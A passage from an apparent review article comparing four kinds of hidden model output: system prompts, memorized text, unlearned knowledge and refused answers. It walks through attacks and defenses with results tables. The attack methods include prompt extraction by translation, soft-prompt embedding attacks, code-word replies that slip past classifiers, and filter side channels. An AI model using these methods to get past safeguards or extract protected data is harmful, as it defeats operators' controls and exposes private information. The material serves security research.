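where A_def and A_adv are the average attention on the tokens of each. When attacks succeeded, the instruction's share tended to be low from the first token of the reply. The underlying scores differed only slightly, but the model converts them into attention weights exponentially, which magnifies the gap. This is a correlation, though the researchers also built a defense on it. They trained a short string of artificial tokens, placed after the instruction, to draw attention back to it. It leaked about as little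 as the strongest existing defenses, which replace the written prompt with learned numbers, and kept the application over 33% more usable. Only someone with access to the model's internals can install it.

An operator with ordinary access has other options. A matching filter withholds any reply that copies a run of words from the prompt. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, compared a filter for five-word matches with an optimized suffix, a short protective text at the end of the prompt. To find one, a language model proposes several candidates, a program scores them, and the model writes new ones based on the best. For a prompt P and a suffix S, the aim is to

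minimize L(P + S) subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ,

where L approximates the leakage under the most successful of 50 attacks, U measures how useful the replies remain, and τ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The table shows how often attacks from a separate collection recovered the full meaning of a prompt.

| Defense | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, reply in another language | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, reply in another language |
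|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% | 42% | 35% |
| Five-word filter | 3% | 48% | 18% | 32% |
| Optimized suffix | 5% | 6% | 8% | 9% |

A translated prompt rarely shares five consecutive words with the original, so the filter misses it. The suffix handled both kinds of request and did not make replies less useful by the researchers' measure. However, these attacks were not adaptive, and Jawad and Brunel do not guarantee protection against new kinds. The percentages are also averages over 59 requests, and an attacker needs only one to work. A reply that reveals half the prompt counts here as a failed attack.

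Session monitoring looks for attackers who send many similar requests. AdvGuard, a system by Nayan and colleagues, screens each message on its own and links it to the most similar earlier one. When a group of linked messages reaches 30 and looks unusual, a classifier decides whether to block the session. On four open models, two attacks that learn from each reply recovered 73–95% of system prompts exactly without AdvGuard and at most 1% with it. AdvGuard wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages.

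A quick attack has to pass only the first screen, and most of the models in *Just Ask* revealed their system prompts after a single request. An attacker can also spread messages over several accounts, a case Nayan and colleagues do not claim to cover.

When a model leaks a secret by avoiding it, a matching filter can't catch the leak because the secret never appears in the reply. A firmer instruction can make the leak worse. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their replies don't depend on the protected value, for example by writing a secret PIN as often as any other number. This may be feasible for short numbers, but the possible values of free text can't all be listed and treated alike. Differentially private inference, which sets a mathematical limit on how much the context can change a reply, has a similar aim.

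### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

The usual security advice is to assume that the prompt will leak. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of the main security risks for language-model applications, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. Operators should keep passwords and keys in systems that the model can't read directly, and enforce permissions outside the model. For example, if a bank's chatbot has a $5,000 daily transaction limit in its prompt, the payment system should enforce that limit whatever the chatbot writes. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application, without seeing the wording.

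The 2026 edition of the list renames the risk "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new category covers any context that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back, including the system prompt, retrieved documents and stored memories.

This advice works well for credentials, because a separate program can hold the key and contact the outside service for the model. It is harder to follow for a personal assistant, which can't manage someone's calendar or explain a medical bill without reading private records. The operator can still limit the damage from a leak by giving the model only the records that the current task requires.

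## Are these one problem or four?

The four cases call for different remedies, but the leaks may still have a common cause. The argument that they do has three premises:

- The source of the hidden output is still available to the model when it answers.
- Training or instructions lowered the output's probability only on some inputs.
- Elicitation is a search for conditions in which that lowering fails.

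If all three hold, some input, some number of samples or some change to the weights will bring the output back, and only removing the source would prevent this. The argument doesn't show that a particular attacker can find a method that works, or how much effort the search would take.

### Do the premises hold in each case?

A system prompt is certainly available to the model, because it is in the context. The evidence is nearly as good that memorized books and refused answers remain in the model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on another author's work brought back memorized books, and ten training examples were enough to restore refused answers. Whether unlearned facts remain is disputed.

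A low output can't settle that dispute. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies networks that store several features along shared directions in their activations. In some of these networks, changing a single constant added to the output brought a suppressed feature back. In others, the feature's internal contribution had weakened, and the same change could not recover it. Training the other features could cause this weakening even when training put no pressure on the suppressed feature's own output.

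The claim that suppression covers only some inputs fits refusals well. It also fits RMU, which disrupts the model's processing once a hazardous topic appears, and book passages, which post-training suppresses mainly while the model behaves like an assistant. It fits system prompts less well, because training can't have lowered the probability of a specific prompt written afterward. Training can only teach the model a general habit of not disclosing instructions, which the operator may reinforce with an instruction of their own. Without the prompt in its context, the model would almost never write that text.

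Suppression can also miss other wordings of the same output. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues) describes 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues in which gradient ascent and NPO stopped models from writing the target answer. The models instead produced paraphrases that contained the same knowledge, because the methods had shifted probability from the target answer to related sequences. A paraphrase is useful to someone who wants a fact or a set of instructions, though not to someone who wants the exact text of a novel.

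Jailbreaks, repeated sampling and fine-tuning are all ways to search for conditions where suppression fails, but those conditions differ between cases. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes edits that stopped a model from completing a memorized secret. Training on the secret itself raised its probability above 90% within one to three steps. The model could simply have relearned it, but a probe could still recover the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations. Fifty steps of training on data without the secret left its probability below 0.3%. Refusals are easier to undo, since training on even an ordinary instruction-following dataset weakens them, while recovering a single stored string may take a more specific cue.

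Some attacks use the suppression itself to find what was hidden. Fairoze and colleagues recovered numbers from a model's context by detecting which ones it avoided. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports a similar attack on unlearning. It looks for changes in the model's behaviour around the suppressed answer, rather than the answer itself, to find what the developer wanted the model to forget. Refusing a wider range of questions was not enough to hide the target. Models treated with DPO and NPO exposed a broad set of forgotten questions, while LUNAR, a method that steers the model towards saying it can't answer, exposed a narrower set more precisely.

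The attacker must still guess which names and kinds of question to try, which is much harder when nothing similar appears in the data the model kept. The one-problem argument covers these attacks only if we also assume that suppression itself changes the model's behaviour in ways an outsider can detect.

### The same attacks on refusals and unlearning

If the argument is right, attacks designed to bypass refusals should also work on unlearned models. Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested this on three versions of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. One version had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU and another through NPO. To keep the comparison fair, they used DPO to train the third to refuse only questions on the topics the others had unlearned.

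They tested each version on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and took the most probable of the four option letters as its answer, so a model could not score badly just by refusing. The original model scored 64.4%, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
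| Erasing a direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Computer-optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Setting up to 2.4% of the weights to zero | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Reading answers from internal layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples reversed 92% of the accuracy loss from RMU, 66% from NPO and 80% from DPO. Refusal training with DPO held up better than unlearning with RMU but worse than unlearning with NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated because the retain set they come from doesn't overlap with the hazardous material, but that set can include general biology.

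The last row of the table, however, suggests that refusal and unlearning work differently. The researchers read answers from an internal layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations and noting which letter scored highest. This worked much better on the refusing model than on the unlearned ones. (The paper's text gives 56% for DPO, but its results table gives 48.2%.) The refusing model apparently still computes many answers and switches to refusal in its later layers, while RMU interferes earlier.

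That difference in mechanism is real, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge was deleted. Reading the model's layers recovered the least after RMU, yet training on ten examples reversed nearly all of RMU's effect. NPO was the hardest to reverse. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper unlearning, though NPO also damaged the model's general knowledge more than RMU did.

A model that picks the correct letters on a multiple-choice test may still fail to give useful answers. With some optimized prefixes, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the most knowledge did not always restore its ability to converse.

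The attacks also required white-box access, which *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found usually makes a large difference. On a Llama 3 8B model unlearned with OrthoGrad, optimized text raised biology accuracy from 27.4% to 62.5%, while two attacks that need no access to the weights left it at 24.7%. One exception was a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM, on which an attack spread over several turns of conversation reached 54.1% and optimized text reached 49.3%. There may therefore be conditions that restore the knowledge but that an ordinary customer can't create.

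Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used a single technique against both kinds of suppression. A model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone who has the weights can skip the tokens and supply numbers that match no word. Starting from arbitrary numbers e, the attack repeats the update

e ← e − α × sign(∇L),

where L measures how unlikely the model finds a chosen opening for its reply, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to e, and α is the step size. The chosen opening is agreeable but doesn't contain the answer.

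An attack tailored to each request overcame refusals at least 99.4% of the time on four open models. A single set of embeddings, trained on 130 requests, worked on 93.6% of the remaining requests to Llama 2. A reply counted as a success mainly if it contained no stock refusal phrase, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct.

They did check correctness for the unlearned facts. A version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter correctly answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books, and the attack raised this to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. But the comparison favors the attack, because the original model had one attempt at each question, while the attack had many and could also count answers read from internal layers. Drawing 100 replies per question, with no special embeddings, recovered 27.8% of the answers. Embeddings trained on a quarter of the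 questions worked almost as well on the others (28.6%), so the embeddings can't have contained those answers.

### Deleting data and enforcing a policy

The opposing case is based on the developer's goal. Yoon, Jun and No argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) that deleting a defined dataset and controlling behaviour are different problems. When someone asks a developer to delete particular records, those records determine the right result, which is a model retrained without them.

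A request to forget how to make bombs doesn't specify how much the model should withhold. It could cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. Even "forget that Paris is the capital of France" leaves unclear whether the model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Someone has to choose the boundary, because it can't be determined from the training data.

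| | Deleting a defined dataset | Enforcing a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed name | Machine unlearning | Suppression, obfuscation, editing or alignment, depending on the aim |
| Baseline | A model retrained without the data, or a stated substitute | The policy's own rules |
| Main test | Similarity to the baseline, including abilities learned from the data | Whether the model keeps to the policy, including under attack |
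| A correct answer to a "forgotten" question | Acceptable if the retrained model gives it too | A failure if the policy forbids it |

The distinction changes what counts as success. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning data without permission and must now unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the general skill it gained. It would then pass a test of non-disclosure, but it would fail a test of deletion if a model retrained without the dataset lacked the skill. By the same reasoning, they classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression, because it measures whether a model can answer hazardous questions, not whether particular documents still influence it.

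One objection they answer is that users care only about what the model reveals. They agree that non-disclosure is often enough, but not when the law or a contract requires the data's influence to be removed. Another objection is that retraining a leading model costs too much. In that case, they say, researchers should name the best available substitute or claim a more modest goal. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if its qualifiers came with explicit guarantees.

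Researchers haven't agreed on the terms. Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining" and removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent "unlearning". Ren and colleagues classify NPO as a method intended to remove knowledge, while Yoon, Jun and No describe it as suppressing outputs.

None of this refutes the one-problem argument, which explains why hidden outputs come back. But the argument doesn't address what a developer has promised, and two cases with the same weakness can still need different standards of success. Yoon, Jun and No themselves treat recovery through harmless fine-tuning as a sign that the data's influence remains, provided a retrained model wouldn't recover in the same way.

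### Differences that affect attacks and remedies

A password is a fixed string, and knowing only part of it is usually useless. An explanation of a dangerous procedure, however, can take many forms. An attacker can assemble it from separate replies, and even a partial answer may help someone who already knows the subject.

The number of training records behind an output also matters. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure of how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on it:

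memorization = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it).

Suppose a model gives a person's phone number 90% of the time if its training data included one web page, and never otherwise. The score is the difference, 0.9, and deleting that page should nearly solve the problem. If a thousand sources answer a chemistry question, the model might answer it 90% of the time when a given source was in its training data and 89.9% of the time when it wasn't. The score is then 0.001, so removing that source's influence barely changes the model, but removing the model's ability to answer the question would require a large change.

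Developers rarely know every relevant source. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Goel and colleagues in which methods for removing known bad data failed badly when the researchers had identified only some of it. Even the broader definition of unlearning assumes that a well-defined set of training examples produced the behaviour. General abilities may not come from any such set, which leaves many refused answers outside both definitions.

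Who can remove a secret depends on whether it is in the model's weights or its context. An operator can delete a system prompt before the next conversation, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights keeps whatever is in them.

The last difference is how easy it is to tell whether an attack worked. Jailbreaks are hard to judge because "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026). Many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Non-expert human judges also struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. An attacker can also get harmful output by asking a model to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied, but this reveals nothing new.

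### The document about Claude's character

One recovered text had features of both a system prompt and a memorized book. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's Soul*). Some replies included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss said that ten regenerations of one reply differed only by a missing parenthesis (quoted in Willison 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). He then had several instances of the model reconstruct the whole text (The Decoder, *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*). The reconstruction was about 14,000 tokens long and covered Claude's values, conduct and relationship with Anthropic.

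Agreement between replies was only moderate evidence, but Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including through supervised learning. She said the extracted versions weren't always accurate but were mostly "pretty faithful". In January 2026 the company published the full text as *Claude's Constitution*. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that the recovered document was not part of the system prompt. The published constitution has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as the published system prompt for Opus 4.5, so that prompt was far too short to contain the 14,000 tokens that Weiss recovered.

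So the text came from the weights, although it reads like a set of instructions and appeared when a user asked for the system prompt. Anthropic therefore could not have withdrawn it by editing a prompt. Barbero and colleagues had already shown that open models can reproduce their post-training data. The Claude case adds a long document from a commercial model, confirmed by its developer.

The case is good evidence that Claude memorized the document but weak evidence that suppression failed, because these accounts don't show that Anthropic had trained Claude to keep it secret. The case also shows that a request for a system prompt can return memorized training text instead, which someone could mistake for the operator's instructions if their only check is whether repeated attempts agree.

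### Which cases are closest

Refused answers and unlearned hazardous knowledge are the closest pair. Both involve abilities that can come from many sources and be expressed in many wordings, and in Łucki and colleagues' experiments the same attacks restored much of the same knowledge. Rando and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this. They list seven difficulties in defining, solving and evaluating security problems, and assign five to both jailbreaks and unlearning, including the lack of clear limits on what an attacker may try. Membership inference, the task of determining whether a given record was in the training data, shares only two with each.

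Memorized passages and unlearned personal records also belong together. Each can often be traced to particular training data, so a developer can specify what to remove, a tester can compare the output with a known text, and a model retrained without that data is a meaningful baseline. The evidence for this pair is less direct, because no experiment described here tested both with the same attacks. This grouping splits unlearning in two, since deleting a phone number has more in common with removing a memorized page than with making a model forget how to cultivate a pathogen.

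System prompts differ most from the other three because they are in the context, where the operator can change or remove them without changing the model. Still, similar jailbreak techniques can extract both system prompts and refused answers, and recovering a system prompt, like recovering memorized text, means getting the exact wording.

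## Do defenses built for one case work for the others?

Researchers already use some of the same methods to protect refused answers and unlearned hazardous knowledge, because the two are similar. Few other defenses transfer as well. A filter that blocks a page of a novel needs a copy of the page, a classifier needs a subject it can learn to recognize, and cleaning the training data doesn't protect a system prompt that an operator writes later. Some defenses also give attackers a new way to find out what is being protected.

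### Disrupting the answer inside the model

Refusal training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, so in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the activations that produce a harmful answer, whatever the input. They call this circuit breaking, and their main version of it *representation rerouting*.

The method grew out of the unlearning method RMU. RMU's random target vector needs careful tuning of its size, whereas rerouting has no target and only moves the activations away from where they were. If h₀ is the original model's activations on a harmful text and h the new model's, training minimizes

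L = max(0, (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations. It equals 1 at the start, when they are identical, and 0 when they are perpendicular, at which point the loss no longer pushes them apart. A separate term, ‖h − h₀‖, keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting term and ends with equal weight on both.

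A model that refuses a harmful request produces no harmful activations to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from their harmful training examples and kept only the answers. They also included refusals among the harmless texts so the model would keep refusing.

Rerouting cut the average success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, one with plain harmful requests and nine with attacks. The success rate of supplying the beginning of a harmful answer fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed. On Mistral 7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. A Mistral model trained against one attack resisted that attack slightly better than the rerouted model did, but the average success rate against it across the tests was 31.7%.

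*Latent adversarial training* prepares a model for attacks that nobody has thought of by disturbing its activations during training. With θ for the weights, h for the activations and δ for a disturbance no larger than ε, the developer solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ) ],

where L is high when the model produces the unwanted output. The inner step finds the disturbance that best brings out that output. The outer step changes the weights so that the model withholds it even then.

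Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training also serve as unlearning methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking on hazardous biology knowledge, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training at six layers. The two versions performed about equally, though the combination resisted some input-based attacks better. Both remained vulnerable to fine-tuning. According to the paper, attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant methods within several hundred training steps.

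Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could also block private or copyrighted text, but their ten tests covered only harmful requests. A developer would have to disrupt the recitation of a novel without disrupting discussion of it, and the two may involve similar activations. System prompts are harder to protect because the model has to process its instructions to follow them. Training could at most target the act of reciting the instructions, and it is unknown whether that would work.

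### Matching replies against a list

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks the model's output as it is generated. If the next token would complete a run of n tokens that appears in the training data (n was ten in the experiments), the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

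Searching hundreds of gigabytes of training text at every step would be too slow. The researchers instead used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an item on its list but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte collection, a filter covering the repeated phrases took up 1.6 gigabytes. With such a filter, the model cannot reproduce any listed phrase exactly.

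GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions matching roughly 150 characters of its training code, but near-copies still got through. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When Ippolito and colleagues began the function with French variable names, Copilot wrote the rest with French names too. Sometimes its output passed the filter without such prompting because the capitalization or spacing differed from the training code.

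This happens because the filter removes single strings and leaves the rest of the model's distribution unchanged. If the model has memorized a passage, the most likely alternative to a blocked token may be a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", after which the passage continues. Ippolito and colleagues found that counting near-copies could as much as double the number of passages a model appeared to have memorized. Their similarity measure may count some passages that a person would not call copies and miss some that a person would.

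An attacker can get a system prompt past an exact-match filter by asking for a translation. A filter could check for a phone number in several common formats, but a model can also spell out the digits. Dangerous answers are the least suited to exact matching because they have no fixed text to match.

### Classifying requests and replies by subject

A trained classifier can recognize a subject in many wordings. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The paper calls this list a "constitution", but it is separate from the document about Claude's character. One rule might allow explanations of school chemistry and another forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of each kind, then translates, paraphrases and disguises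 them with known jailbreaks. The developer trains one classifier on requests and another on replies. The reply classifier scores the text at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense that used classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours, no one submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the researchers built another version, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it. This version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The strongest evidence from human testers therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version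 practical enough for ordinary use.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around classifiers of this design. Some attackers scattered the parts of a request through harmless text and had the model put them together. Others had the model answer in code words, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. Such disguises also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

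To catch coded replies, they built an *exchange classifier*, which reads each reply together with the request. It cost more to run, so they next had a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated them. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a classifier, and the system then combined the two scores:

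z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. It reports compute relative to what the earlier classifiers used, not to what running the protected model takes.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
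|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The compute savings are clear, but the security gain is less certain. Testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for separate classifiers, they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. Skilled outsiders also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. The refusal rates count every blocked request, including any that deserved blocking.

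All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier for those subjects should work equally well on hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to unlearn, because it classifies the text regardless of how the model came to produce it. To detect text from a novel, a classifier would need the book itself, or some looser way of matching against it, because no general rule separates the novel's sentences from other fiction. An exchange classifier that also received the system prompt as input might detect a translated copy of the prompt in the reply, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

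Neither kind of filter protects an open-weight model, because the filter is separate software and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. This is true even of the probe, which reads the model's activations but only produces a score that other software must act on.

### Keeping the material out of the weights

Developers of open-weight models can try to keep the model from learning the material at all. For memorized text, the easiest step is deduplication, which means removing repeated copies from the training data, though a model can still memorize a passage it sees once. Deduplication does little about dangerous knowledge spread across many different documents.

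O'Brien and colleagues tested removing a whole subject from the pretraining data. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the pretraining data for documents containing at least two of those terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two and stayed in. A small classifier could then judge the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search caught.

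Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the filtered data showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking could resist, with or without latent adversarial training. This fits the distinction between suppressing knowledge and removing it, since an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows.

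Filtering training data did not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone put in its context, for example through a search tool. Filtering can't protect a system prompt either, because a model can read and repeat text in its context whatever its training data left out. Circuit breaking helped when the hazardous information was in the context, so the two defenses complement each other. None of the defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

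Filtering also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Loosening the filter keeps more useful science but lets more dangerous text through. The paper instead proposes letting the model learn the subject in a reserved part of the network, then deleting that part.

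During training, the treatment of each text depends on its label:

- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a confident label passes through the whole network and can update all of it.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some text on the unwanted subject is unlabelled, because that text mostly updates the reserved weights anyway, probably since related knowledge is already there. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

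Shilov and colleagues also used localization to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's original performance on the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. When biology articles had instead been filtered out of the training data, the attacker needed 85 million tokens, or 92 million if medicine, chemistry and environmental science had been filtered out as well. Localization was therefore about as hard to reverse as the stricter filtering, and it left more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects intact. It required about 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

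A model trained on filtered data can still learn some of the removed subject from the documents that remain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore train the model against the subject while it is still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed data.

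Ordinary training continued between the suppression steps and could repair the damage that gradient ascent usually does to a model's other abilities. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the table shows how much medical text an attacker needed before the model could predict medical papers as well as one trained on all the data.

| Defense | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
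|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters. But 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and the attack eventually succeeded against every defense. A model can also improve on this measure by learning how medical papers are written, as well as by learning medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions instead, the model with token filtering had caught up with the suppressed one by the end of the attack.

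Filtering alone lasted for 0.10 million tokens in this experiment, at least 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The three studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery, so their figures show which defense did best within each study but not how long any would hold in practice.

Keeping material out of the training data works best for a book or a personal record, because a developer can identify its source, although quotations and copies elsewhere can keep parts of a book in the data. If a deletion request arrives after training, the developer has to retrain the model, unless they reserved weights for that material in advance. Many refused answers, such as how to get into a locked car, draw on general knowledge that no developer would want to remove.

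### Defenses that reveal what they protect

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that a filter that blocks everything on a list also lets an attacker test whether something is on the list. If the system doesn't output a string that the model would almost certainly have written, the filter probably blocked it. Any string the system does output can't be in the protected data, provided the filter catches every exact match.

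The researchers put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys into a filter for GPT-Neo, an open model, but never trained the model on them. By testing one possible next token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter alone, using around 340,000 queries on average. The attacker had to know how the protected text began, which is easy for a key file with a standard header. The researchers also used Copilot's filter to work out that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

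Session monitoring would be harder to evade if it linked similar messages across accounts, but comparing users' messages can also leak what they sent. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a similar filter for images, which rejected any image resembling an earlier submission. They submitted images and used the rejections to determine, with perfect accuracy, which of 2,000 images other users had sent.

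Even deduplication can reveal training data. An attacker who plants altered copies of a suspected training image can later check whether the model learned from them. If it didn't, deduplication probably removed the copies because the original was also in the data. In one setting, this attack identified 98% of the target images that were in the training data, with one false alarm per 10,000 that were not. The best attack on models trained without deduplication identified 6.3% at the same false alarm rate. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated text leaks much more data in ordinary use than this attack reveals.

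Unlearning can reveal what a model was made to forget. A clinic might make its assistant forget that a particular patient receives HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses that one, the refusal reveals the secret. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, an attacker with black-box access identified the forgotten person or relationship in every test with a single target. On one benchmark, the attack reconstructed 95% of the forgotten questions, although about a third of the questions it proposed were wrong. The unlearning method NPO suppressed the answers more thoroughly, so that the models' replies on that benchmark shared no words with them, but the attack still recovered 96% of the questions.

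An attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning can go further and reconstruct the deleted text. A developer may keep both versions for auditing, and an open-weight developer who publishes an unlearned update can't recall the original. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that starts with the model's token embeddings. Unlearning changes the embeddings of the tokens in the forgotten text, which gives the attacker a short list of words to work with. The attack then builds up sentences from that list and scores each candidate x by

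[PPL_after(x) − PPL_before(x)] / PPL_before(x)^A.

PPL is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and A grows with the length of the text. The score is high for fluent sentences that unlearning made much less likely. On Llama 2 7B unlearned with gradient ascent, the attack exactly reconstructed 95% of the forgotten samples from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, without access to any of the text beforehand.

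The original model already contained this text, so an attacker with both versions had other ways to extract it, but comparing them also reveals which text somebody wanted deleted. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on the data just before unlearning it, and material from pretraining may be harder to reconstruct. A method such as RMU, which changes only a few internal layers, should leave the embeddings unchanged, so this attack would have no list of words to start from.

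These traces create a dilemma for a developer who must prove that a deletion took place. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure the evidence of deletion for an answer y to a question x as

G(x, y) = average over the answer's tokens of [log p₀(token) − log pᵤ(token)],

where p₀ is the original model and pᵤ the unlearned one. The developer can show an auditor that G is large for the deleted data and near zero for everything else. But a large change in the model's behaviour may also be visible to outsiders. None of eleven unlearning methods combined good evidence of deletion, little visible trace, thorough forgetting and intact performance on other data. Three of them, including NPO, failed only on the last.

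Their solution has the original model draft each reply, then computes G for the draft. If G is too high, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused the problem. In their tests, this matched a retrained model on both evidence and visible traces. However, the original model helps to answer every question, and its weights still contain the data that was meant to be deleted. The method is therefore closer to an output filter than to deletion, and it would not satisfy a legal duty to remove the data's influence.

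### Each defense across the four cases

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, "expected" means the effect follows from how the defense works, and "unknown" means neither experiments nor the defense's design establishes what the effect is.

| Defense | Memorized book page | System prompt | Unlearned fact or knowledge | Refused request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: hides hazardous biology, but fine-tuning restores it | Tested for circuit breaking: large drop in jailbreak success |
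| Exact-match filter | Tested: stops exact copies but not near-copies | Tested: misses translations | Expected: catches a listed fact only in the listed forms | Expected: fails, because answers have no fixed wording |
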